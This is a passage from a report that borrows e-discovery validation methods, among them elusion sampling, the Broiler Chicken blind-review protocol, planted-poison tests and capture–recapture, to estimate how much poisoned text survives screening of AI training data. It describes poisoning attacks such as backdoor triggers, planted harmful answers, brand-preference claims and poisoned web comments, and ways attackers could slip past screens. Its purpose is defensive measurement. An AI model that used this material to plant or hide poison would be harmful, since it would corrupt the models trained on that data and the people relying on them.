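One reply is to let a batch pass with a few errors in the sample. Levine considers a batch of 2,000 documents in which an error rate of 10% would be unacceptable and 1% would be fine. A sample of 29 with no errors allowed rejects the unacceptable batch 95% of the time, but it also rejects the acceptable one about 25% of the time. With a sample of 61 and up to two errors allowed, the chances of passing the unacceptable batch and of rejecting the acceptable one are each 5% or less. Dimm accepts that this works but points out that each additional error allowed requires a larger sample, which the test was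 meant to avoid. If a curator with 1,000 reviews allowed up to two poisoned documents instead of none, a pass could rule out only poisoning rates above 0.63%, rather than above 0.30%.

The objection is also weaker for a curator than for a lawyer. A lawyer whose search has 80% recall has probably done enough, so failing the test is a false alarm. But if a curator finds even one poisoned document in a random sample of 1,000 from the web corpus, the best estimate is that the corpus contains 100,000, which is a good reason to stop and investigate. The curator can also report the higher bound instead of treating the result as pass or fail.

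With a web corpus, a test of this size is more likely to be too lenient. A corpus with 10,000 poisoned documents would pass an accept-on-zero test of 1,000 documents about 90% of the time.

Dimm's question about what to do after a failed test is harder to answer, because repeating the test until it passes makes a false pass more likely. If the true rate stayed at the limit through five independent samples, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, at least one would pass about 23% of the time. Roitblat acknowledges in a footnote that drawing a new sample adds a chance of error, but calls it small and suggests raising the confidence level to compensate.

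That correction quickly uses up a small review budget. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 5% over five planned draws, a curator could allow 1% for each. If the 1,000 reviews have to cover all five, each sample contains 200 documents, and a clean one gives an upper bound of about 2.3%, compared with 0.3% for a single clean sample of 1,000. Dimm's remedy is a test with several stages, planned together to control the total risk of error.

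Dimm also objects that one judgement can decide the result, since calling a single borderline document irrelevant can turn a failure into a pass. Reviewers who see almost nothing but irrelevant documents may start to overlook relevant ones. Because the sample comes only from the discard pile, every relevant document they miss makes the search look better.

Reporting a bound instead of a pass or fail partly solves this problem. If a reviewer calls one doubtful document clean instead of poisoned, the bound for the web corpus falls from 470,000 to 299,000, which is a large change but doesn't reverse the result. The curator can also ask a second person to read doubtful documents and count any that remain doubtful as poisoned.

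Neither measure helps with poison that no reviewer questions. Dimm's solution is to draw the sample from the whole collection, so that a change in the reviewers' standards affects found and missed documents alike. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* reports that judges in litigation over Uber and insulin pricing have also refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

### The trouble with standard sample sizes

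Many lawyers choose a sample size by entering 95% confidence and a 5% margin of error into a calculator, which returns about 385 documents for almost any large collection. That margin applies to the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant, and is too wide for an elusion rate that should be far below 5%.

Bat-Leah works through an example in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*. Lawyers have reviewed 50,000 of 150,000 documents and want to know how many relevant ones they missed in the other 100,000. They sample 383 of these and find five relevant. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, is about 0.4% to 3%, or 400 to 3,000 missed documents.

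The same sample result is good evidence of an adequate search only if the lawyers had already found many relevant documents. If they had found 30,000, recall would be between 91% and 99%, which is excellent. If they had found only 4,000, recall could be anywhere from 57% to 91%.

Bat-Leah recommends first deciding what the test has to establish. If the lawyers who have found 4,000 relevant documents need at least 75% recall, they can miss at most 1,333, which is 1.33% of the unreviewed pile. Assuming the true rate is about half that, Bat-Leah calculates that they need to sample 1,078 documents and find no more than seven relevant ones. In her example the reviewers find three, which puts the elusion rate between 0.06% and 0.81% and recall between 83% and 99%.

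A curator can also use this approach to choose a sample size, starting from the largest number of remaining poisoned documents they would tolerate. If that number is M and the accepted set contains N documents, the curator needs to review about 3N/M documents and find none poisoned. Lowering the bound for the web corpus to 10,000 poisoned documents would take about 30,000 clean reviews, thirty times the budget.

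Sample sizes used in litigation are far smaller than this. Hedin's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* sets a default of 6,000 documents for checking what a keyword search excluded, and 1,200 for exclusions based on metadata such as file type. The table shows what we could conclude about the web corpus from samples of some common sizes if every sampled document were clean.

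| Sample size | Where it comes from | Upper bound on the rate | Upper bound on poisoned documents in the web corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | 95% confidence and a 5% margin | 0.78% | 775,000 |
| 1,000 | The curator's whole budget | 0.30% | 299,000 |
| 2,400 | Top of the typical range that Sidley reports | 0.12% | 125,000 |
| 6,000 | Hedin's default for keyword searches | 0.05% | 50,000 |

Hedin warns that when relevant documents are extremely rare, any sample small enough to afford may be too small to be informative. A lawyer then has to look for other evidence that the search worked.

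### Why 75% recall is not enough against an attacker

Litigators often accept recall of 70% to 80%. Schieneman and Gricks describe *Global Aerospace*, in which a court accepted a target of 75% for a review of about 1.3 million documents. Studies had measured lower recall for the alternatives, about 20% for keyword searches and 60% for people reading every document.

The missed documents may also contain little that is new. In *FOMO*, Roitblat (2021) gives the example of a party that has found 100,000 relevant documents at 80% recall and so has missed 25,000. Whether it should keep searching depends partly on how likely those 25,000 are to contain significant new information.

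Roitblat (2020), in *Is there something I'm missing?*, had already tested this on one collection. A topic model, which groups documents by words that tend to occur together, identified 100 topics in the relevant documents. A classifier then found about 80% of those documents. The ones it found covered all 100 topics, so the missed documents added none. Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, reached a similar conclusion from modelling and two datasets, even at moderate recall.

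This reasoning works because a lawyer usually needs to see a fact only once, but a poisoned document that reaches the model can do just as much harm even if the screen caught others like it.

The documents a screen misses may also have more in common than the ones it catches. Suppose one attacker plants 800 crude documents and another plants 200 that imitate ordinary text. A screen that removes all 800 and none of the 200 has 80% recall but lets one of the two attacks through completely.

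An attacker who expects a screen to remove 80% of the poison can also compensate by publishing five times as much, planting 1,250 documents to get 250 into the accepted set. Lawyers searching a company's files don't face this problem, because the number of relevant emails doesn't grow when they search well.

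## The case for sampling the whole process with blind reviewers

A legal review can miss a relevant document because a classifier ranks it so low that nobody reads it, or because a reviewer reads it and marks it irrelevant. Lawyers usually draw an elusion sample only from the unread documents, so the sample can reveal the classifier's misses but not the reviewers'.

Reviewers have many chances to make such mistakes in continuous active learning, probably the most common form of technology-assisted review. The classifier keeps learning from their marks, and they keep reading until few relevant documents turn up. By then they have marked some documents relevant and others irrelevant, and left the rest unread. To estimate recall from an elusion sample, lawyers divide the number of documents marked relevant by the sum of that number and the estimated number of relevant documents among the unread.

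Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, objects to this calculation in an article for ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. He argues that it assumes reviewers made no mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a relevant document, it drops out of the calculation, and if a reviewer wrongly marks an irrelevant one as relevant, it counts as a success. Both kinds of mistake also go into the classifier's training data.

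### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The best-known alternative comes from an antitrust case about chicken. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois issued a validation protocol written by Maura Grossman, of Grossman and Cormack, who was the case's special master. A party that believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents draws three random samples:

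| Part of the collection | Documents sampled |
|---|---|
| Documents the review identified as relevant | 500 |
| Documents a person read and marked irrelevant | 500 |
| Documents the software excluded, which nobody read | 2,000 |

The party shuffles the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of where each came from or how anyone had marked it. An attorney who knows the case, and who may have worked on the original review, then judges them all.

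Statisticians call this a stratified sample. Each of the three samples covers a different fraction of its part of the collection, so the party has to weight the results:

**estimated relevant documents in a part = size of the part × relevant documents in its sample ÷ size of its sample**

Recall is the estimate for the first part divided by the sum of all three estimates.

Forrest illustrates the difference with an imaginary collection of five million documents:

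| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

With only the sample of unread documents, estimated recall is 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples it is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. (The article's table gives the total as 530,000, but that is a slip, and its recall calculation uses the correct 605,000.)

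Nearly all of the drop comes from documents that reviewers wrongly dismissed. Correcting only for the 25,000 documents wrongly marked relevant would lower recall to 74%. Sampling error is small, at about 2.6 percentage points either way. But Forrest's imaginary reviewers perform very poorly, recognising only 43% of the relevant documents they read. The protocol's importance in practice depends on how often real reviewers miss that many.

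The Broiler Chicken order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but it doesn't set a pass mark. It also tells the parties to consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the review had already found.

### What blind samples have found

The most detailed comparison comes from a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurer. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) had ten experienced barristers search 169,000 documents for material on ten broad topics. They searched for each topic once with Grossman and Cormack's software and once with a leading commercial tool. They were to stop when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

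The researchers estimated the commercial tool's recall in three ways. The original reviewers read a random sample of the documents left unread, which is the elusion test the tool's maker recommends. An independent reviewer then read the same sample. Finally, an independent reviewer who could not see any earlier marks read a stratified sample of the whole process. The researchers planned to draw 400 documents from each of ten groups, defined by how the two searches had treated them, and 1,600 that neither search had brought up.

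The lawsuit settled before the work was finished, so only six topics have blind estimates. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, a companion paper from the same team (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues), gives somewhat different figures for the blind test. The table includes both versions.

| Topic | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, independent reviewer | Blind test, O'Halloran and colleagues | Blind test, Harbison and colleagues |
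|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% | 59% |
| Average | 70% | 69% | 52% | 57% |

The original reviewers' elusion test gave a higher recall than the blind test on five of the six topics. The gap on those five was 16 to 36 points in O'Halloran and colleagues' figures, but the gap on topic 3 almost disappears in the companion paper's figures. The review of that topic with the commercial tool had also ended early.

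Using an independent reader did not by itself fix the elusion test. The average barely changed, while results for individual topics varied widely in both directions. The blind test changed both where the documents came from and what the reader knew about them, so the study can't separate the two effects. The researchers are also not neutral, since Grossman and Cormack developed the competing software and Grossman wrote the protocol on which the blind test was based.

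Harbison and colleagues suggest a plausible reason why the elusion tests gave high recall. People reading an elusion sample usually know that it is supposed to contain nothing relevant and that finding little will make the review look good. Consciously or not, they apply a stricter standard of relevance than they did during the review. On topic 6, which the lawyers had defined vaguely, the two elusion tests gave recall of 98% and 100%. The researchers think the vague definition let readers justify dismissing almost everything.

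A blind reader can still be wrong, or have a different idea of what is relevant. Pairs of barristers who judged the same documents agreed on between 56% and 97% of them, depending on the topic. On the topic with 56% agreement, another pair had agreed 89% of the time. Lawyers brought in for quality control disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. If a blind reader has a broader idea of relevance than the original reviewers, measured recall will fall even if those reviewers followed their instructions.

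In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that recall is useful only for comparing methods. They describe two ways to build blind judgements into a review, so that reviewers can compare its recall with what people would have achieved by reading everything. For example, a recall of 64% is less worrying if a complete human reading would have done no better.

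A study by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026 found a larger gap. Keeling and colleagues had a team of 24 reviewers use active learning to search 45,004 documents from the public archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Documents counted as relevant only if they showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for certain drug laws. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the team's elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so its estimated recall was 100%. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, without seeing how anyone had marked them, and judged 73 relevant, of which the team had found 64%.

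The 64% is 47 of 73, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 75%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. According to a passage of the study quoted by ACEDS, the two figures "answer different questions". The elusion sample measured what the software had discarded, but the team had lost relevant documents that reviewers read and marked irrelevant. The study attributes the 64% to the reviewers, their quality control and their calibration, so the figure may not apply to other teams. Keeling presents the findings in *Results Are In*, on the blog of Relativity, which makes the software used in the study.

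Some elusion samples do include documents that people have dismissed. Sidley describes a patent dispute over portable neck fans in which the plaintiff sampled a pile of about 660,000 documents, some unread and some dismissed. The sample of 2,397 contained two relevant documents, which suggests about 530 in the pile. A later keyword search of the pile found 28 relevant documents, and the special master doubted the sample partly because it included none of them.

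That is weak evidence against the sample. A random sample of that size would include, on average, only about 0.1 of any particular 28 documents, and finding 28 is compatible with an estimate of 530. The sample's weakness was that the plaintiff's own side judged the documents and knew where they came from.

### What the courts have ordered

In April 2025, Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh of the federal court in New Jersey ruled on this problem in litigation over insulin prices. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), the plaintiffs and the defendant Express Scripts disagreed about how to train the classifier, when to stop, how to validate the results, what to disclose, and whether to set a recall target.

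Express Scripts wanted to validate its review with an elusion sample. In the order, which ACEDS quotes, Singh was "reluctant to force a responding party to adopt validation metrics" chosen by its opponent. But she found that Express Scripts had not shown that its method was reasonable, and feared "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". She ordered the company to follow the Broiler Chicken process, including a sample from the full set of documents. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* says the court avoided dictating a specific method, which is hard to reconcile with that order.

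Singh based the decision on the "limited record" before her, so a court might still accept an elusion test backed by better evidence.

In the litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, a March 2024 order required Uber to disclose recall and prevalence but set no minimum for either (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*). Forrest, who advised plaintiffs' lawyers in this case and the insulin case, reports that in another ruling the court rejected Uber's proposal to use only an elusion sample and required samples of the same sizes, and from the same three groups, as in Broiler Chicken.

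Courts have not settled on one standard. A validation order in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020) opens with almost the same wording as the Broiler Chicken protocol. But Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2024 order in litigation over social media addiction that requires "reasonable steps" to validate a review without defining them. *Joint Status Report* (2026), a July filing in another case, shows that the parties were still asking the judge to choose between their validation methods.

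### The argument about burden

Parties that produce documents have reasons to resist a fixed protocol. They argue, in Ahmadia and colleagues' summary, that the party holding the documents knows best how to search them and that its search need only be reasonable and proportionate. Document review is already expensive. Ahmadia and colleagues cite one case in which handling 322,524 documents cost about $792,000, and a survey in which review accounted for about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents.

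The protocol itself adds little reading. At 50 documents an hour, its 3,000 documents take 60 hours, compared with 48 for an elusion sample of 2,400. Redgrave's team spent 1,123 hours on the original review. But the protocol requires an attorney who knows the case, whose time may cost much more than an ordinary reviewer's. If the results suggest that the review missed too much, the party has to continue the review and may have to validate it again.

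Disclosure may be a greater burden. Under the Broiler Chicken order, the party must give its opponent a table of all 3,000 documents, showing which part of the collection each came from and how the attorney judged it, along with any relevant, nonprivileged documents it had missed. Weiner and Backhouse (2019), lawyers at the firm Littler, say the protocol attracted attention because it touches on whether parties must disclose validation sets, including irrelevant documents and their own coding decisions.

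A fixed sample size can also be too large for a small case. A sample of 3,000 would be 15% of a collection of 20,000 documents. The order allows a party to object to the sample sizes for this reason and to ask the special master for help if the other side disagrees.

These objections justify adjusting the sample size and limiting disclosure, but not ignoring the reviewers' mistakes. Even Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work at Relativity, recommend a single sample across the whole collection when a review combines several methods. A curator usually has no opponent demanding access to the documents, so the main burden is the reading. But 3,000 reviews is three times the limit in this report's two examples.

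### When the people who run the screen also test it

Blind review limits the bias of the person reading the sample, but the people who set up the test can still influence the result. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes several ways a party could weaken a legal review, deliberately or by mistake. The party could stop training the classifier too early, or leave a mailing list out of the training examples so that the classifier never learns to find relevant messages from that list. It could also alter a document so that classifiers consistently misclassify it, which would be data poisoning by the party running the search.

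Another method exploits the way lawyers report results. Suppose one classifier searches for documents on two topics, and nearly all the relevant ones are about topic A. The classifier may find most of those and almost none on topic B, yet overall recall will still look good. Guha and colleagues point out that standard validation figures cover the whole collection and can hide failures in a subgroup. Using a blind reader would not correct this unless someone also calculated the results for each topic.

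A company that screens its own training data has similar opportunities to skew the estimate. A low estimate may let it release a model sooner, and it could get one by defining poison narrowly or by drawing several samples and reporting only the cleanest.

The curator can prevent much of this by writing down the definition of poison and the sample sizes before anyone reads a document. Someone outside the screening team should draw the sample from the frozen dataset and keep a table like the one in the Broiler Chicken order, showing where each document came from and how the reader marked it. Attackers might learn from a published table which documents pass, so the curator could show the whole table to an outside auditor instead. Guha and colleagues are fairly optimistic that the right procedures can prevent abuse in legal review.

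### Applying the protocol to training data

Screened documents fall into three groups: those that were flagged, those that a person read and cleared, and those that nobody read. The last two make up the accepted set. An elusion sample drawn from the entire accepted set already covers documents that people wrongly cleared. But the result still depends on the sample's reviewers, who may know that the documents are supposed to be clean.

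How many reviews each group should get depends largely on its size. Suppose people had read and cleared 20,000 documents in the web corpus of 100 million. Even if all 20,000 were poisoned, they would add little to a bound of 299,000 poisoned documents. Human mistakes could matter much more in the fine-tuning set, where people might have cleared 4,000 of the 10,000 accepted records.

When the curator samples these groups separately, each sampled document represents N/n documents, where N is the size of its group and n is the number sampled from it. If every sampled document is clean, the 95% upper bound on the residual count is about three times the largest N/n among the accepted groups.

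To see why, let the poisoned shares of the two accepted groups be p₁ and p₂, and the sample sizes n₁ and n₂. When the shares are small, the chance that both samples are clean is about:

**e^−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)**

This equals 5% when n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ is about 3. The number of poisoned documents consistent with that limit is largest when they are all in the group with the larger N/n.

In the fine-tuning set, the curator could sample 400 of the 4,000 cleared records and 600 of the 6,000 unread ones. Each sampled record would represent ten, so the upper bound would be about 30 poisoned records, the same as the shortcut gives for a simple random sample of 1,000. Sampling 500 from each group would raise the bound to about 36, because each sampled unread record would represent 12.

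The Broiler Chicken proportions would work poorly for the web corpus. Out of 1,000 reviews, they leave about 667 for unread documents, which raises the upper bound from 299,000 to about 450,000. Because there are so few cleared documents, the curator could include them in one random sample of the whole accepted set and use only a small share of the reviews on flagged documents.

Reviewing some flagged documents is still worthwhile because it shows how many are really poisoned, which the curator needs to estimate recall. It also means the reviewer can't assume that everything in the mixed sample is clean.

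To hide where each document came from, the curator should shuffle the sample, remove scores and labels, and display every document in the same format. If the flagged documents are all obvious spam, reviewers could still guess that anything fluent had passed the screen. The curator can add flagged documents that only narrowly failed, counting them separately so they don't distort the estimates.

### Correcting for poison that reviewers miss

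Hiding the source of the documents removes one reason to overlook poison, but a careful reviewer may still fail to recognise it. The reviewers' sensitivity, s, is the share of poison they recognise. If a share p of the accepted set is poisoned, a document chosen at random from that set is both poisoned and recognised with probability p × s. The review gives a bound on this product, so the curator has to divide it by s to get a bound on p.

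Assume that reviewers don't mark clean documents as poisoned, or that a second look corrects them when they do. The chance that they find no poison in n documents is then (1 − ps)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

**(1 − ps)ⁿ = 0.05**

**ps ≈ 3/n**

**p ≈ 3/(n·s)**

If a reviewer has sensitivity s, n of their reviews count as about n × s perfect reviews. With s at one third, 1,000 reviews that find no poison count as about 333. The upper bound for the web corpus triples from 0.3% to 0.9%, or from 299,000 poisoned documents to about 897,000. For the fine-tuning set, after allowing for its small size, the bound rises from 28 records to about 88. Restoring the original bound for the web corpus would take about 3,000 reviews.

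The success rate s was one third in the small pilot mentioned earlier. Because the pilot had only six readers, the exact 95% interval for s runs from about 4% to 78%, which would put the bound for the web corpus between about 0.4% and 7%.

A curator can measure s by adding known poisoned documents to the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch. These have to be shuffled in with the real sample because, as Harbison and colleagues note, reviewers' judgements depend on what they expect to find and how often they find it.

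Measuring s uses up part of the budget. Suppose the curator adds 100 known poisoned documents to 900 from the accepted set, and reviewers recognise 33 of the 100. The 95% lower bound on s is then about 25%. If reviewers mark none of the other 900 as poisoned, the upper bound on the poisoned share, p, is about 3 ÷ (900 × 0.25), or 1.3%, which is 1.3 million documents in the web corpus. Either bound could be wrong, so the chance of error may be as high as 10%. Using 97.5% confidence for each would keep it to 5% but raise the bound on p further.

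Another way to measure s is to have two reviewers read some of the same documents, as the barristers did with 10% of theirs. If one reviewer finds 20 poisoned documents and the other recognises 15 of them, the second reviewer's sensitivity is about 75%. This only works if the shared documents contain enough poison, which a random sample of a web corpus probably won't. The estimate is also too high if both reviewers miss the same difficult documents.

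For a fixed number of reviews, reading each document once lowers the bound more than reading half as many documents twice. If two readers each have a sensitivity of one third and make independent mistakes, at least one will recognise a poisoned document 56% of the time. With two readers per document, 1,000 reviews would cover 500 documents, equivalent to about 278 perfect reviews. Reading 1,000 documents once is equivalent to about 333 perfect reviews.

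The Redgrave researchers instead tested their expert by showing him an AI system's reasoning for documents he had marked irrelevant, and he changed ten of them to relevant. Cameron calculates that the expert's original reading had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, a sensitivity of at most about 88%. But nobody checked whether the ten changes were correct, so the AI may have persuaded him to mark irrelevant documents as relevant.

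None of these methods gives a value of s that holds for every attack. Annotators found no defect in 32% of Poison Fountain documents. If those documents contained nothing a reader could notice, an attacker could use only documents of that kind. The reviewers' sensitivity to that attack would then be zero, and no number of clean reviews would put an upper bound on how much of the poison remained.

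## The case for testing the screen with planted poison

When poison is rare and reviewers may not recognise it, reading a few hundred more documents adds little. A curator can instead measure how well the screen works by mixing documents known to be poisoned into a copy of the data and counting how many the screen catches. Estimating how much poison remains in the real accepted set requires a further step.

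### A proven method or a measured result

Schieneman and Gricks wanted lawyers to sample each result, while Grossman and Cormack would sometimes rely on studies of the method instead. In *Comments on "The Implications of Rule 26(g)"*, Grossman and Cormack (2014) drew an analogy with the *Daubert* standard, which American courts use to decide whether an expert's scientific evidence is reliable enough to hear.

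The case for planting poison rests partly on how poor the alternative can be. In *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2018) re-examine the *Global Aerospace* lawsuit, in which the party producing the documents promised at least 75% recall and later reported 81%. The sampling error was so large that the true figure could easily have been below 75%. The estimate also covered only the software's selection. According to an independent assessment, the people who then read the selected documents recognised about 70% of the relevant ones, which lowers overall recall to about 57%.

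Researchers can make much better measurements in a laboratory. For one set of tests on 290,000 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, six professional reviewers spent six weeks labelling documents on 34 topics. That much work is worthwhile because researchers can reuse the labels for every tool they test, whereas a sample from one lawsuit is useful only for that lawsuit.

Grossman and Cormack consider a method proven only if it succeeds on many topics and collections. A method that finds everything four times out of five and nothing the fifth time averages 80% recall, but few lawyers would accept a one-in-five chance of complete failure. The evidence also applies only to methods like the ones tested. In a 2008 trial, one team found 62% of the relevant documents and none of the other three found more than 16%. Many vendors still cited Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study as evidence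 for products that the study did not cover.

Grossman and Cormack compared document review to roasting a turkey. Roitblat replied that cooking a turkey in a laboratory may not show how one cooked in your own kitchen will taste. He also thought they had overstated the burden of measuring each result.

The two sides later moved closer together. By 2020, Grossman and Cormack were recommending that lawyers test a tool in advance and validate each result afterwards, adding that "Neither is a substitute for the other."

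That is good advice for a curator too, but a curator has to rely more on the test in advance. Grossman and Cormack warn in the same chapter that sampling gives no reasonable estimate of a very small percentage, and the poisoned share of a web corpus is probably very small. A curator can also run the test with the actual screen on a copy of the actual data, which removes much of the difference between Roitblat's laboratory and kitchen, although the curator still chooses the poison.

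### How to run the test

The curator starts with a copy of the raw data, taken before the first filter, and fixes the version of the screen to be tested. Someone outside the team that built the screen prepares the planted poison, preferably of several kinds, and keeps a list of the plants. If real poison would arrive in a comment under a web page, the plants should arrive that way too, so that text extraction and every later step act on them. After running the screen, the curator checks which plants remain, then deletes the copy so that none of them ends up in training.

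The test should include any people who take part in the screen. If a classifier flags 90% of the planted examples, but a reviewer has to confirm each flag and recognises 70% of the flagged examples as poison, the screen removes only 63% of the planted examples.

A curator can test an automatic screen without any human review by planting poisoned documents, since the curator already knows which ones they are. Measuring recall from a random sample could take millions of reviews, but 200 planted documents would give an estimate however rare real poison is.

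Suppose the screen catches 180 of 200 plants, or 90%. Reviewers have also checked what it flagged in the real data and confirmed 500 poisoned documents. If the screen catches real poison at the same rate, those 500 are 90% of the total:

**total = 500 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 556**

**missed = 556 − 500 ≈ 56**

More generally, if the catch rate is R:

**missed = confirmed × (1 − R) ÷ R**

The curator tested only 200 plants, so the catch rate is uncertain, with an exact 95% interval of about 85% to 94%. The screen would have missed about 88 documents at 85% and about 33 at 94%.

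The 500 may also be an estimate. If the screen had flagged 20,000 documents, a curator able to review only 1,000 would have to rely on a random sample. Finding 25 poisoned documents in that sample would suggest 500 in the flagged set, with a 95% interval from about 325 to 735. Even if the catch rate were exactly 90%, the number missed could then range from about 36 to 82.

These numbers are far smaller than the 299,000 that a clean random sample of 1,000 cannot rule out in the web corpus. The improvement depends on real poison being as easy to catch as the plants, an assumption the random sample doesn't need.

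### When real poison is harder to catch

A curator is likely to choose plants that resemble published attacks, and the screen's developers may have used the same attacks to tune it. Real attackers have a reason to write something different. If the screen caught only half of the real poison, 500 confirmed documents would mean another 500 had got through. If it caught only a tenth, 4,500 would have got through. The curator would see the same 180 plants and 500 confirmed documents in every case.

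Experiments by Graf and colleagues show how widely catch rates can vary. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. The researchers planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed quality filters, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each page paragraph by paragraph, and checked whether the poison remained.

| Planted poison | Documents | Poison still present after rewriting |
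|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repetition of the preceding text | 310 | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than its rival | 300 | 65.3% |

If a curator pooled all 1,167 documents, rewriting would appear to remove 81% of the poison, but it removed only 35% of the claims about companies. Using 35% instead of 81% in the formula makes the estimated number of missed documents eight times as large, so a curator should report the catch rate for each kind of poison separately.

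The result also depends on what the curator counts as poison. The 6.7% is the share of documents that still contained the trigger, but 70.0% still contained the harmful answers.

Planting many variations of the same document can make the test look more precise than it is. Suppose the 200 plants are 20 variations on each of ten templates, and the screen catches every variation of nine templates and none of the tenth. The catch rate is still 90%, but the curator has only ten independent results. The exact 95% interval for nine successes out of ten runs from about 56% to nearly 100%, so the number of poisoned documents missed could be as high as 400. The same problem affects real attacks, because documents built to one pattern tend to pass or fail together.

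Planting poison can also change how the screen behaves. A detector that looks for outliers may stop treating a document as unusual once the curator has added 200 others like it. A step that removes duplicates may delete plants only because they resemble one another, and the test would count them as caught. A human reviewer who meets a plant every fifty documents may become more alert, and so catch a larger share of the plants than of real poison that turns up once in a million. *Recall, Magical Thinking, and the Assessment of eDiscovery* (2016), a blog post about legal review, cites research going back to the Second World War on how people lose concentration when what they are watching for is rare.

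### Comparing two screens

A curator can also estimate the number of missed poisoned examples without planting any, by running two screens on the real data and comparing what they catch. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

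Let screen A catch a poisoned documents and screen B catch b, with m caught by both. If the screens work independently, the share of B's catch that A also caught, m ÷ b, is an estimate of A's recall. Dividing A's catch by that recall gives the total:

**total = a × b ÷ m**

Subtracting everything that at least one screen caught leaves the number that both missed:

**missed by both = (a − m) × (b − m) ÷ m**

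If screen A catches 400 documents, screen B catches 300, and 240 of the documents appear in both sets, the estimated total is 500. Together the screens catch 460, so about 40 remain.

People have to confirm what each screen catches. A false alarm raised by only one screen makes the overlap look smaller and the estimated total larger. With legal documents, the reviewers may not agree on which ones are relevant. Grossman and Cormack describe two typical reviewers who each mark 100 documents relevant and have 67 in common. The formula would put the total at about 149, including 16 that neither reviewer found. But some of the disagreement may come from different opinions about relevance rather than missed documents.

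The formula undercounts badly when both screens have trouble with the same documents. Suppose the data contains 600 crude poisoned documents and 400 subtle ones. Each screen catches 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and within each group their mistakes are independent. On average:

| | Crude | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Caught by A | 540 | 40 | 580 |
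| Caught by B | 540 | 40 | 580 |
| Caught by both | 486 | 4 | 490 |
| Missed by both | 6 | 324 | 330 |

The curator sees only that each screen caught 580 poisoned documents and that both screens caught 490 of the same ones. From these counts, the formula estimates that about 17 poisoned documents remain, but 330 actually do. The large overlap among crude documents makes both screens look reliable. If neither screen could catch subtle poison, the data could contain any amount of it without changing the estimate.

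Screens that specialise in different things cause the opposite error. If one mainly catches faulty code and the other faulty prose, they will flag few of the same documents, and the formula will overestimate the total. Developers who train two text classifiers on similar examples should worry more that both will miss the same documents. A curator can check for this by running both screens on the same planted documents. If the screens tend to miss the same ones, the curator should treat the two-screen estimate as too low.

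### Following a comment into the training data

Planted tests can also show how much poison would get through if someone tried a particular route. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published HALFLIFE, a method for estimating this for comments under web pages. It multiplies the chances that a page can receive poison, that the crawler and text extractor keep it, and that the filters let the page through.

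To estimate the first of these, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and detected comments on 3.4%. They replaced existing comments in the archived pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, because posting on live websites could have harmed people. They then ran the pages through the extractor and filters used for *Olmo 3*'s data.

| Stage | Share that passes this stage | Share of all crawled pages remaining |
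|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages. The overall figure is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. A further step to remove duplicates made no difference.

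The 0.13% is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen crawled page ends up in training. It doesn't measure how much of today's training data is poisoned. Graf and colleagues note that it exceeds Wikipedia's share of *Olmo 3*'s documents (0.067%). For poisoned comments to reach 0.13%, someone would have to post on every page with comments.

The first stage, unlike the others, measures the attacker's opportunity. Once a poisoned comment is on a page, it has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data (71.9% of 5.5%), so the screen's recall for this kind of poison is about 96%. Recall is high mainly because the filters discard most pages with comments, including harmless ones.

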